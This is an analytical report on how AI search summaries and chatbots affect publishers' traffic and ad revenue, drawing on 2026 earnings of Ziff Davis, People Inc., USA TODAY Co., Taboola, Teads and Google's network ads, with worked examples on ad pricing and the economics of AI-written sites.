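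Small publishers lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, it fell 60% for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

Total pageviews in Chartbeat's network fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025. Clicks between pages of the same site grew from 38% to 41% of the total, and visits with no recorded source, such as those from links in emails and messaging apps, grew from 7% to 10%. A publisher whose remaining readers open more pages can therefore lose a large share of its search traffic without losing as large a share of its ad income.

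### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots also link to news sites, but they send few readers. They account for less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network, although pageviews from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year. Across Press Gazette's 50 US sites, chatbots account for an average of 0.4% of visits, with 0.2% at the New York Times and 1.7% at Reuters.

Chatbots sent these sites about 12 million visits a month, or 0.4% of 3.1 billion. The sites lost roughly 660 million monthly search visits between July 2024 and July 2026, so chatbots replaced about one in fifty of the lost visits. If visits from chatbots tripled every year, they would reach about 110 million a month in two years, a sixth of the search loss.

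Some visits from chatbot apps have no recorded source, so the true number of chatbot visits is higher than the recorded number. Even if chatbots caused all of the growth in visits without a recorded source, that growth would be three percentage points of traffic, compared with the nine points that search lost in North America in a year.

### Overviews arrive in France

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, more than a year after nine other European countries got them. Glenn Gabe, a consultant who helps companies recover lost search traffic, published charts of French clicks to five unnamed websites. Clicks or click-through rates fell by roughly 45% to 70% at three sites and held steady at the other two. Daily clicks fell from about 750 to 400 at one site and from about 80 to 25 at another (Rijo, 2026, *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*).

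Traffic to those three sites fell suddenly on the launch date, so Google's changes probably caused most of the fall. But Google launched AI Mode and a new search box in France on the same day, so the charts don't show how much of the fall was due to Overviews alone. There is also no control group, and much of France goes on holiday in late July.

Five sites can't give an average for France either. If the third site lost 58%, the middle of the range, the mean loss across the five is about 35%. If Gabe had picked the five at random, the margin of error would run from no loss to about three quarters. But he didn't pick them at random, and he doesn't say how many sites he examined. If he examined 50 and only those three lost clicks, the mean loss would be 3.5%.

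Wikipedia could provide a better estimate, because its French edition, a control group in 2024, is now the one that has changed. An effect should be easier to see there than it was in the English edition, because 77% of the French edition's traffic comes from France.

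## Advertising revenue at three publishers

When an ad-funded website loses a visit, it loses the advertising revenue that visit would have earned, an amount most publishers keep private. Three large American publishers have reported changes in both traffic and advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Ziff Davis owns the technology site CNET, the games site IGN and the coupon site RetailMeNot. People Inc. owns *People*, Allrecipes and Investopedia. USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, publishes *USA TODAY* and many local newspapers.

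### Traffic and revenue side by side

*Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the results of Ziff Davis and USA TODAY Co., and *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) covers People Inc. All changes are from the third quarter of 2025.

| | Ziff Davis | People Inc. | USA TODAY Co. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic measure | Organic visits from Google | Visits to 19 main sites | Monthly unique visitors |
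| Change in traffic | −37% | −26% | −14% |
| Advertising measure | Advertising and performance marketing | Digital advertising | Indirect digital advertising |
| Change in advertising | −7.7% | −8% | −32% |
| Change in total revenue | −5.6% | −5% | −7.4% |
| Change in adjusted EBITDA | −16% | −7% | −36% |

Adjusted EBITDA is a company's own measure of operating profit. It leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and whatever the company considers exceptional, so it is a poor basis for comparing publishers. The Ziff Davis figure comes from *Ziff Davis Google Referrals* (Torossian, 2026). Torossian, who runs a public-relations firm, took it from the earnings call.

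The traffic figures aren't comparable either. Ziff Davis's figure covers only visits from Google, while People Inc.'s covers visits from all sources, but only to 19 sites out of more than 40 brands. USA TODAY Co. counts visitors, not visits. Someone who used to arrive from Google ten times a month and now arrives four times still counts as one visitor, so the company's 14% decline probably understates its drop in visits.

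Ziff Davis includes performance marketing with its advertising. A site earns this revenue when a reader does something such as buying a product through an affiliate link. USA TODAY Co.'s indirect advertising is space sold through programmatic auctions and the networks that supply rows of recommended links, rather than by the company's own staff.

If Google had supplied 21% of Ziff Davis's advertising revenue, a 37% fall in Google visits would reduce that revenue by 7.7%, assuming every visit earned the same and prices had not changed. Google may have supplied more than 21% of visits, because visits from search tend to earn less. Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., called search visitors the company's lowest-value users by CPM. Advertisers have little reason to bid high for a person who arrives for one answer without logging in.

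When a site loses low-value visits, its average revenue per visit rises. Suppose a site has 50 visits worth 1 cent each and 50 worth 3 cents each. If it loses 26 of the 1-cent visits, its revenue falls by 13%, but its revenue per visit rises by 18% even though no advertiser has raised a bid. People Inc.'s digital advertising revenue per core session rose by about 24%, and some of that increase probably came from losing low-value visits.

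### Which ad space a publisher loses first

A large publisher sells some of its ad space directly, at a higher price, and the rest at auction. When visits fall, it still has enough impressions for the direct campaigns, so it loses only auction revenue. For example, a publisher with 6 million impressions a month might sell 2 million directly at a CPM of $15 and the other 4 million at auction at a CPM of $2.50.

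| Impressions lost | Direct sales | Leftover space | All advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 14% | $30,000 | $7,900 (−21%) | $37,900 (−5%) |
| 26% | $30,000 | $6,100 (−39%) | $36,100 (−10%) |
| 75% | $22,500 (−25%) | $0 | $22,500 (−44%) |

With a 26% loss, the publisher's advertising revenue falls by 10%, close to the 8% at People Inc. The example also helps explain why USA TODAY Co. is the exception in the first table. Its 32% fall covers only leftover space, which falls faster than traffic.

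This protection lasts only until the leftover space runs out, after which the publisher in the example loses 1.5 cents per lost impression instead of a quarter of a cent. Direct sales may also shrink earlier than the table shows, because advertisers can book smaller campaigns once the audience has fallen.

Losing programmatic revenue also reduces profit by almost as much, because serving those ads costs a publisher almost nothing. USA TODAY Co.'s indirect advertising now brings in roughly $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter, down from about $37 million in the same quarter of 2025. That $12 million drop is only 2% of the company's revenue, but it equals more than half of the $21 million decline in its adjusted EBITDA.

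### What Ziff Davis's lost visits were worth

Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, told analysts that links to the company's pages had appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times its clicks from Google Search. The company did not disclose the number of clicks, but the ratio implies a little over 270 million. If both figures cover the third quarter, Ziff Davis's Google clicks fell by about 160 million from about 430 million a year earlier.

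Ziff Davis's advertising and performance marketing revenue fell by $15.5 million, to $186 million. Even if the lost clicks caused the whole fall, each was worth only about 10 cents. The example site that earns $15,000 from a million visits gets 1.5 cents per visit. At that rate, the lost clicks would have cost Ziff Davis $2.4 million, less than a sixth of the fall. Somebody choosing a laptop on CNET is surely worth more to advertisers than the average reader, so each lost click was probably worth between 1.5 and 10 cents.

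Search may not have caused all of the decline. According to Shah, the technology and shopping brands have had the steepest falls in search traffic, but that division's revenue fell only 3.8%, to $82 million. Revenue in Health and Wellness fell 9.5%, and the reported problem there was that MedPage Today, a news site for doctors, had lost market share. A site can lose drug companies' advertising to rivals without losing search traffic.

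Ziff Davis's Technology and Shopping division may do even worse in future. The company wrote down the division's goodwill by $29.6 million. Goodwill is the amount a company paid for its acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets, and a write-down usually means the company expects them to earn less than it once thought. "We're not planning on a search recovery," Shah said. The company is focusing on video, apps, email and selling products through social media.

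### Appearances in AI results are not lost clicks

The 2.7 billion figure comes from Search Console, Google's free service that shows website owners how their pages do in search. It counts how often a link to a Ziff Davis page appeared in an AI answer. Shah compared these appearances with clicks from all of Google Search, including ordinary results, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*. The ratio of ten appearances to every click therefore doesn't show that nine in ten readers took the AI answer and left.

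Ordinary results also appear far more often than people click on them. In Seer Interactive's data for September 2025, people clicked on 2.52% of impressions for pages that Overviews cited. At that rate, 270 million clicks would take nearly 11 billion impressions. A ratio of ten to one between AI appearances and all clicks is therefore neither high nor low. The count of AI appearances also measures links rather than readers, so an answer that cites both CNET and its sister site PCMag probably counts twice.

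If AI links brought 8% of Ziff Davis's Google clicks, the share that Agarwal and Sen found for Overview links in their experiment, the 2.7 billion appearances produced about 22 million clicks, a click-through rate of 0.8%. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a website that opted out of the AI features to measure how many clicks they had been bringing. If Ziff Davis's share were also 21%, it would have had 57 million clicks from AI links, a rate of 2.1%. The website that opted out may also have gained some clicks on its ordinary listings afterward, in which case its net loss of clicks was less than 21%.

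Ziff Davis should now be able to replace these guesses with a count, because Search Console began showing clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode at the start of December (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*).

Publishers might earn money from appearing in AI answers even when users don't click. Shah said that marketers increasingly consider a publisher's visibility in AI answers when they choose where to advertise, but he has advertising space to sell and gave no revenue figures for this effect. Shelby (2026), in *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them*, notes that Google's impression counts cannot show whether the visibility mattered to users.

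### How much of the fall was due to AI

People Inc. attributed its loss of sessions mainly to "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences". In its presentation, the company reported 82% penetration of AI Overviews, presumably meaning that 82% of searches relevant to its sites show one. That is about twice the 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the higher figure is plausible for a company whose sites explain recipes, mortgages and symptoms.

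Overviews alone are still unlikely to have caused the whole 26% fall in sessions. In the experiment, an Overview reduced organic clicks by about 40%. Even if the share of searches showing an Overview had risen from zero to 82% within a year, the publisher would have lost only about 33% of its visits from Google. Google would therefore have had to bring about four fifths of all sessions to explain the fall. If Google brought half, the same rise would have removed 16% of sessions.

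Ziff Davis's loss is harder to explain this way. Its Google visits fell about 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and then a further 37%, leaving about 49 of every 100. Going from no Overviews to one on every search would leave 60. Either the newer Overviews reduced clicks to these sites more than the ones in the experiment did, or something else took a good part of the traffic. AI Mode and chatbots are obvious candidates, since people do ask chatbots which laptop to buy, but changes to Google's rankings or weaker interest in games or gadgets would look the same in the company's figures.

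USA TODAY Co. blamed its loss of indirect advertising on fewer search referrals and on two causes that have little to do with AI. It lost a programmatic partner, and since 15 June Google has enforced a spam policy against "back button hijacking". Sites do this by tampering with the browser so that the back button opens another page, often one full of ads or recommended links, instead of returning the reader to the search results. A publisher that stops doing it loses impressions even if just as many people visit. The third quarter was the first full quarter under the policy.

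The example with direct and leftover space gives a very rough idea of the proportions. In that example, 14% fewer impressions cut revenue from leftover space by 21%. For the total fall to reach 32%, the other causes would have to cut the remaining revenue by 14%. Search could be responsible for more of the fall than this example suggests, because the count of visitors misses people who now come less often, but some of those missing visits would also have gone to a back-button page.

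Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* adds that Reed cited inflation as well as changes in how consumers search. All three companies have some reason to emphasise AI. USA TODAY Co. is suing Google, Ziff Davis is suing OpenAI, and executives rarely say unprompted that readers have lost interest.

People Inc. and USA TODAY Co. also lost revenue outside their digital businesses. People Inc.'s print revenue fell by $25 million, or 16%, which AI Overviews cannot explain. At USA TODAY Co., digital revenue fell by about $13 million, and the loss in indirect advertising was nearly as large. Revenue from the rest of the business fell by about $28 million. People Inc.'s parent company, formerly IAC, had a net loss of $687.5 million, mainly because its shares in the casino company MGM Resorts fell in value.

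### Revenue that does not need a search visit

People Inc.'s digital revenue rose 2% to $288.5 million, its twelfth consecutive quarter of growth, although its digital advertising revenue fell. Licensing revenue rose by $17.3 million, or 49%, to $52.7 million, as Apple News, AI companies and other partners paid more to use the company's articles. The rest of its digital revenue fell by $12 million, so total digital revenue would have fallen 4% if licensing had stayed level.

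Some of the lost sessions may therefore have moved elsewhere. Reading an Allrecipes article in Apple News does not count as a visit to Allrecipes, but People Inc. can still earn money from it. This works much better for a company with famous brands and a legal department than for a blog.

Subscriptions are another alternative. USA TODAY Co.'s revenue from digital-only subscriptions grew for the third consecutive quarter, and the average subscriber paid a record $10.82 a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026). At 1.5 cents a visit, one subscriber brings in as much a month as about 700 search visits. But people have to find the newspaper before they subscribe, and fewer now find it through Google.

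Other publishers with loyal readers have had mixed results. News Corp's revenue rose 6% to $2.28 billion in the same quarter, but profit in its News Media division, which includes its newspapers, fell 40% to $18 million.

All three companies in the table are also cutting costs. USA TODAY Co. has a programme to save $100 million a year, People Inc. is cutting 195 jobs, and Ziff Davis will have 10% fewer employees by the end of 2026. Lost traffic may not be the only reason for the Ziff Davis cuts. AI now writes more than 90% of the code changes that the company's programmers propose, so Ziff Davis may need fewer people even with the same number of readers.

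### Small sites

A small site usually has no sales staff to make direct deals, which would protect its revenue. It sells nearly all its ads through auctions, so its revenue falls in line with visits. In Chartbeat's data, small publishers also lost 60% of their search traffic over two years, compared with 22% at large ones.

The example site with a million visits a month gets 40% of them from search. A 60% fall in search visits would reduce its monthly revenue by 24%, from $15,000 to $11,400. Its costs are $13,000, so a profit of $2,000 would become a loss of $1,600. With a large publisher's 22% fall in search visits, revenue would drop to $13,680 and the site would still make a profit of $680.

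The music site Stereogum has reportedly lost 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D has reportedly closed. People often cite both as examples of how AI search affects independent websites. Neither business has to publish accounts, so outsiders know much less about their finances than about Ziff Davis's.

The average 60% fall in search traffic is too small to explain a 70% loss of revenue at Stereogum. Even if all of the site's visits had come from search, a 60% fall would have reduced its revenue by 60%. Many readers of a music news site presumably come directly or through social media, and if search brought in half of Stereogum's revenue, losing all its search traffic would explain only 50 of the 70 points. If the 70% figure is right, lower ad prices or fewer visits from social networks must also have contributed.

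A closure is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on the owners' costs, their savings and what else they could do with their time. Travel blogs are exposed to AI summaries, which can tell somebody how many days to spend in Lisbon. But Google's ranking changes of September 2023 reduced visits to many small blogs months before Overviews appeared, and a blog that closes in 2025 or 2026 may have been losing money since those changes.

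Raptive and Mediavine, which manage advertising for thousands of independent sites, are well placed to replace such individual accounts with an average. They see each site's impressions, prices and revenue, so they could separate the effect of lost visits from that of lower ad prices. The average would have to count sites that have closed since the starting date as earning nothing. Leaving out closed blogs like The Planet D would make the group look healthier than it was.

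## Native advertising networks and AI-written websites

Publishers lose money first on leftover ad space, which includes the rows of sponsored links under their articles. Taboola and Teads, two of the largest networks that fill those rows, are listed companies that publish quarterly results covering thousands of websites. Outbrain, Taboola's long-time rival, bought the French advertising company Teads for $900 million in February 2025 and later took its name. At the start of 2026, Taboola forecast growth. By November it expected less revenue than in 2025, and Teads had withdrawn its forecast.

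### How the box under an article makes money

A publisher adds a native advertising network's code to its pages. When a reader nears the end of an article, the network's software fills a box with headlines and small pictures, under a title such as "You may like". Some of the links lead to other articles on the same site and the rest are ads. On many sites, the box is now a feed that keeps loading links as the reader scrolls.

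Advertisers usually pay per click, so an ad that nobody clicks on earns nothing. The software therefore favours the ads with the highest expected revenue:

revenue per thousand impressions = 1,000 × CTR × CPC

A mattress company that pays 40 cents a click and gets a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.65% generates $2.60 per thousand impressions. A website that pays 10 cents a click for visitors to a slideshow about ageing film stars needs a CTR of 2.6% to match it. The need for a higher CTR helps explain why so many of these headlines hold back the one fact the reader wants to know.

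Taboola (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $476.8 million and kept $192.4 million after paying publishers, so publishers received about 60%. At Teads they received 57%, according to PPC Land (2026). Both companies call payments to publishers "traffic acquisition costs" (TAC) and the amount they keep "ex-TAC gross profit". With a 60% share, the publisher earns $1.56 per thousand impressions from the mattress ad, below the $2.50 CPM of an ordinary ad in the earlier examples.

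Networks sometimes pay publishers in advance to secure ad space. This protects a publisher's income from falling traffic for a while, and the network bears the loss if the visitors don't come. Taboola wrote off $12.2 million of these prepayments in the second quarter, after dropping some of the publishers it had paid.

### Labels on sponsored links

A sponsored link works partly because it looks like a link to another article. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers an ad deceptive if it misleads people about being an ad, even if every claim about the product is true. In its 2015 guide for businesses, the FTC recommends a label close to the headline or picture, with words such as "Ad" or "Sponsored Advertising Content". It advises against "Promoted Stories", because readers may think the publisher is endorsing the product. The FTC can hold agencies and networks responsible as well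 as advertisers. It does not require a fixed label, so a borderline case depends on what an ordinary reader would understand.

European Union law bans companies from using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that they paid for it. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled in 2014 that a box of Outbrain links on the *Independent*'s website did not make it clear enough that the links were ads. In 2016, Bashir, Arshad and Wilson examined five native advertising networks, including Outbrain and Taboola, and found that they still did not disclose the payments prominently. Labels have since become more common, but small grey type above a row of pictures is easy to miss.

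These rules require advertisers to disclose payment but not the use of AI, so a "Sponsored" label is enough even if a model wrote the headline. Advertisers can therefore comply without the "AI-generated" label that reduced clicks in the beauty campaign.

### The third quarter at Taboola and Teads

The figures below come from Garza's *What Taboola.com (TBLA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) and *Teads Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The payments to publishers are the difference between the other two amounts. All changes are relative to the third quarter of 2025.

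| | Taboola | Teads |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $462m (−7%) | $235m (−26%) |
| Paid to publishers | $274m (about −15%) | $142m (about −25%) |
| Ex-TAC gross profit | $189m (+7%) | $94m (−28%) |
| Publishers' page views | Roughly steady | Down 20% to 60% at some |

Taboola's gross profit grew only because the company kept more of each dollar, about 41 cents, up from 36 a year earlier. Its publishers together received roughly $47 million less. Individual publishers may not have got worse terms, since Taboola had dropped some publishers and was earning more from higher-margin business. Still, a rise in the network's profit is not evidence that the websites carrying its links are doing well.

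According to Stockwatch (2026), Taboola forecast in February that its 2026 revenue would be $1,993 million to $2,054 million, about 6% more than the $1,912 million it earned in 2025. In November it lowered its forecast to between $1,880 million and $1,900 million, about 1% less than in 2025. It still expects ex-TAC gross profit to grow by 6%.

Taboola has cut that profit forecast by about $19 million at the midpoint since August. Almost all of the cut is in the fourth quarter, for which the company now expects a tenth less than its August figures implied. Steve Walker, its finance chief, blamed a fall in the number of ads that readers see on each page, possibly because they scroll less.

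### Why Teads fell further

Teads divides its business into brand advertising for large companies and "direct response", which is mostly the old Outbrain business of selling clicks on sponsored links. Direct-response gross profit after payments to publishers fell 30% in the second quarter and 50% in the third, to $20 million. David Kostman, the chief executive, blamed AI search summaries and changes to search rankings for reducing publishers' page views. He said page views at premium publishers were down 15% to 25% in August, a larger fall than the 10% to 15% that PPC Land reported for the third quarter of 2025.

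Lost search visits probably explain less than half of a 25% fall in page views. In Chartbeat's North American data, search went from 21% of publishers' page views to 12% in a year, which would have cut total page views by about 10% if nothing had replaced the lost visits. Teads's publishers may rely on search more than Chartbeat's do. Fewer page views also can't explain the whole fall in Teads's direct-response profit. If page views fell by 20% in the second quarter, profit per page still fell by about 12%. Even if they fell by 40% in the third quarter, profit per page fell by a sixth.

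The two companies have different mixes of publishers. Adam Singolda, Taboola's chief executive, says the company depends relatively little on search because many of its publishers have substantial direct traffic. Taboola also supplies news to Samsung and Xiaomi phones, where readers don't have to come through Google. These differences could account for much of the gap, although "steady" page views across a network may include traffic from new publishers that offsets losses at old ones.

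Both networks also made cuts of their own. Teads closed some low-margin advertisers' accounts and removed low-quality websites, mostly in 2025. Those decisions should have had less effect on the year-over-year comparison by the third quarter, but the decline got steeper.

USA TODAY Co. lost advertising because of Google's ban on "back button hijacking", but the ban's effect is easier to measure at Taboola. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) gave websites two months to comply before enforcement began on 15 June. Taboola had a product called Explore More, which showed readers more articles and ads when they pressed the back button. The company had expected it to contribute over $20 million of ex-TAC gross profit in the second half of the year, or about $10 million a quarter, according to PPC Land (2026). Adding that back would raise Taboola's third-quarter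 growth from 7% to about 13%, close to the second quarter's 12%, so the ban can account for the whole slowdown.

Digiday reported that Outbrain offered publishers a similar feature, and Outbrain may have lost money too. If the feature had brought in 5% of Teads's direct-response profit, about the same share as at Taboola, losing it would account for about $2 million of the $20 million that the business lost. On the day enforcement of the rule began, Google also stopped the back button from triggering its own full-page ads.

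Advertisers' budgets may explain more of the decline in Teads's other business, where gross profit after payments to publishers fell 14%. Kostman cited an unexpectedly weak August in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Television advertising grew 37% and makes up about a fifth of that business, so the rest must have shrunk by roughly a fifth. Other companies in the market had mixed results. Revenue at Criteo, which sells advertising mainly for online shops, fell 11% as large advertisers and fashion brands cut their budgets (Rijo, *Criteo net income drops 85% as third-quarter revenue falls 11%*, 2026). But display advertising on websites and apps rose 5% at the selling platform Magnite (Rijo, *Magnite net income gains 70% to $34m*, 2026).

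The merger left Teads with about $628 million of debt at 10% interest, which comes to about $63 million a year. Its adjusted EBITDA for the first half of 2026 was $7.7 million. The debt leaves Teads less money for new products and advance payments to publishers. Taboola, which had more cash than debt, won the contract to place ads on Fox News this year.

Teads also wrote off its remaining $272 million of goodwill in the third quarter. Its finance chief said this followed a fall in the share price, so the write-off mostly reflects investors' opinion of the company and is not separate evidence about web traffic.

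### Cheap headlines and thumbnails

A native ad consists of a short headline and a small picture, so current AI tools can make nearly all of it. An advertiser with 20 headlines and 10 pictures has 200 combinations. A model can also imitate the style of a news site's own headlines, which helps the ad blend in and makes it harder for readers to notice a small ad label.

Testing headlines for clicks is much cheaper than testing them for sales. An advertiser needs about 66,000 impressions of each version to tell a click-through rate of 0.65% from one of 0.78%. Each version then gets about 470 clicks, which cost $190 at 40 cents each. The sales test described earlier needed 14,000 clicks per version. An advertiser with a small budget will therefore tend to choose the headlines that attract the most clicks, including from people who never buy. Ads that match the style of the surrounding articles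 could make this worse, since some people will mistake them for news and click.

The model can also write the page that the ad links to. Many native ads lead to an article that recommends a product, and a copywriter used to have to write each version. An advertiser can now give every headline its own matching article, and it has to label those articles as advertising too.

Taboola's AI buying tools are still too small to affect its results much. Over 300 advertisers have used Realize+, its counterpart to Google's Performance Max. Taboola (2026) told analysts in August that advertisers had spent only a few million dollars through conversations with AI assistants. DeeperDive, its AI product that answers readers' questions on publishers' own sites, is growing faster and now has more than 14 million users on over 100 sites. DeeperDive may bring in new advertising, but readers who get an answer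 near the top of the page have even less reason to scroll down to the sponsored links.

### Counting AI-written websites

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 AI-written news and information sites in May 2023, 1,271 in May 2025 and 2,089 by October 2025. It includes a site only if the site publishes a substantial amount of AI-written text with little human oversight, looks as if people wrote it, and does not clearly disclose its use of AI. One site in its 2023 research published about 1,200 articles a day.

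NewsGuard's analysts first recognised AI-written sites largely by mistakes, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer left in an article. Newer models rarely leave those traces, so NewsGuard's count probably misses a growing share of sites. It also leaves out recipe, travel and shopping sites. Some of the growth in the count may come from better searching, and because the list includes every site found since 2023, some of those sites may have closed. The count is a minimum for how many such sites have existed and gives little indication of how many people read them.

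Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counted articles instead. It took 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran AI-detection software on them. AI-written articles reached about half of new ones in late 2024. Graphite estimated that the software wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If the software flags 50% of articles, the true share *p* satisfies

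0.994*p* + 0.042(1 − *p*) = 0.50

which gives 48%, so those errors hardly matter. The sample could matter more. Many news publishers block Common Crawl, which makes human writing look rarer than it is, and newer models may fool the detector more often.

Graphite also found that only about 14% of the articles ranking in Google's results were AI-written. AI-written articles therefore had much less than half the search traffic, although they made up half the articles. AI-written pages that nobody visits don't take ad impressions away from newspapers.

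### Money that reaches made-for-advertising sites

Advertisers lose money to made-for-advertising sites, which are related to AI-written sites but not the same. These sites have cheap content, many more ads than ordinary sites and often few regular readers, so they buy most of their visitors from social networks or native networks. They existed long before language models, and some AI-written sites carry hardly any ads.

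In the ANA's 2023 study of $123 million of advertising, made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the spending and 21% of the impressions. Advertisers paid about $18.5 million for 7.5 billion impressions on these sites, or $2.47 per thousand, compared with $3.73 elsewhere. Ad-buying software that looks for the cheapest impressions will tend to choose these sites. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, too many for an employee to check.

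The ANA counted these sites by matching the addresses where ads ran against a specialist company's list. Such a list can miss sites that change their address, and it depends on someone's judgment of how many ads are too many. Ordinary publishers can also run such pages. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Forbes had a separate section of its website with far more ads than its normal pages. The 21 advertisers were large companies that had volunteered, so the 15% may not apply to the whole market.

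The ANA's later benchmark put the share of spending on made-for-advertising sites at 6.2% in 2024. Advertisers did start avoiding these sites, but the two percentages may not be comparable because different advertisers took part. The result also depends on which media each survey includes. Television apps don't have made-for-advertising web pages, so if 41.6% of the money goes to internet television, as in Fiducia's 2026 figures, 15% of web spending would be only 9% of the total.

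### What a made-for-advertising site earns

A visitor to a slideshow might view 10 pages with eight ads each, or 80 impressions. If advertisers pay $2.47 per thousand impressions (CPM) and intermediaries take 29%, the site keeps $1.75 per thousand, or 14 cents per visit. It buys each visit through a native network for 10 cents. The table covers a hypothetical site with 100 new articles and 100,000 visits a month.

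| | Freelance writers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one article | $50 | $0.10 |
| Cost of 100 articles | $5,000 | $10 |
| Ad revenue | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Cost of buying the visits | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | −$1,000 | $3,990 |
| Visits an article needs to break even | 1,250 | 3 |

The 10 cents is a generous assumption. At $10 per million tokens (fragments of words), a 1,000-word article costs less than 2 cents to generate, which leaves more than 8 cents for a picture.

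AI makes this small site profitable but matters less to a large one. With a million visits and the same 100 articles, the site would make $35,000 with freelance writers and $39,990 with AI. Cheap text therefore mainly makes it possible to run many small sites, or one site covering thousands of narrow subjects.

Sites that rely on search save even more. If a visit costs nothing and earns 14 cents, a $50 article needs about 357 visits to pay for itself, while a 10-cent article needs one. A spammer can publish 10,000 articles for $1,000 and make money even if Google shows almost none of them to anyone. But AI Overviews can take visits from these pages too, perhaps especially from those that answer simple questions.

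### Google and the ad networks respond

In March 2024 Google banned "scaled content abuse", the practice of publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The rule applies whether people or AI wrote the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove which it was. Google later said that, by its own measurement, its changes that spring had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. According to PPC Land, Google has also linked manual search penalties to whether a site may advertise since December 2024, which threatens sites that buy their visitors through Google Ads.

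Google has also earned money from AI-written sites. In 2023 NewsGuard found ads for 141 major brands on such sites, and Google had served more than 90% of them. Native networks have a similar conflict of interest, because a made-for-advertising site can both buy clicks from a network and sell ad space through it.

After the ANA published its findings, selling platforms including Magnite and PubMatic began excluding made-for-advertising sites from packages of ad space. Taboola tightened its standards in the second quarter of 2026 by dropping publishers whose ad space performed too poorly for advertisers. Walker said that poor sites make a whole network's results look worse, so advertisers cut their budgets without saying why. Taboola chose which publishers to drop based on advertisers' results, not on whether AI wrote the articles, so the removals do not show how many AI-written sites it had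 carried.

The remaining publishers may have gained. Walker said ad rates rose because the clean-up and the end of Explore More had reduced the supply of ad space. Taboola did not say how much of the increase came from each change. Thousands of new AI-written sites have the opposite effect when they add impressions to the market.

A search ban would do little harm to the site in the table, because the site buys all its visitors. An advertiser boycott would hurt it much more. If enough advertisers refused to bid and the site's CPM fell from $1.75 to $1.25, each visit would earn only the 10 cents the site paid for it, leaving no profit even if the articles cost nothing to produce.

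## What Google's accounts show about advertising on other websites

Taboola and Teads together sell roughly $3 billion of advertising a year. Google sells about ten times as much on other companies' websites and apps, and its parent company, Alphabet, reports every quarter how the number of those ads and their average price have changed. These filings are the closest thing to a public record of the price and quantity of ads on the open web. In the third quarter of 2026, Google showed 14% fewer ads on these sites and apps than a year earlier and charged 14% more per ad on average.

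### The Google Network line

Alphabet divides its advertising revenue into three lines. "Google Search & other" covers results pages, Gmail, Maps and the Google Play app store, and YouTube has its own line. Google Network covers ads placed in space that Google doesn't own, through three Google products (PPC Land, 2026). AdSense puts ads on other people's websites, and AdMob puts them inside mobile apps. Google Ad Manager provides the software and auctions that larger publishers and broadcasters use to sell their ad space.

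In its filing for the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet (2025) measures Search in paid clicks and cost per click, and Network in impressions and cost per impression. Cost per impression is the revenue from impressions and clicks divided by the number of impressions, so it equals the CPM (cost per thousand impressions) divided by 1,000.

Google keeps most of what advertisers pay for a search ad but passes on most of what they pay for a Network ad to the website that shows it. According to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, the company generally records the full price of a Network ad as revenue and the website's share as a cost. When Google acts as an agent, it records just its own fee. Moving a campaign to the agent arrangement therefore lowers Network revenue even if the website earns as much as before.

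Alphabet's payments to partners rose 10% to $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes what Google pays phone makers and browser companies to send it searches, and the filings do not show how much websites receive.

### Fewer ads at a higher price

The changes in clicks, impressions and prices below come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and the revenue figures come from *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

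| Third quarter of 2026, change on a year earlier | Search & other | Google Network |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Paid clicks +8% | Impressions −14% |
| Average price | Cost per click +4% | Cost per impression +14% |
| Quantity × price | 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12 | 0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98 |
| Reported revenue | +12%, to $63.35bn | +1.4%, to $7.45bn |

For Search, multiplying the changes in volume and price gives the reported change in revenue. For Network, it gives a fall of about 2%, but revenue rose slightly. Rounding explains only about one percentage point of the difference. A year earlier, impressions fell 5% and prices rose 6%, which implies a slight rise in revenue, but revenue fell 2.6%. Some Network revenue, perhaps software fees, probably comes from neither impressions nor clicks, so the price measure excludes it. An error of a few points is too small to cast doubt on the 14% fall in impressions.

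A website that loses 14% of its impressions needs prices to rise 16% to earn the same, so a 14% rise almost makes up for the loss. The example site that earned $15,000 a month would earn about $14,700. But few sites are average, and at the higher price a site that kept all its impressions would earn 14% more, while one that lost half of them would earn 43% less.

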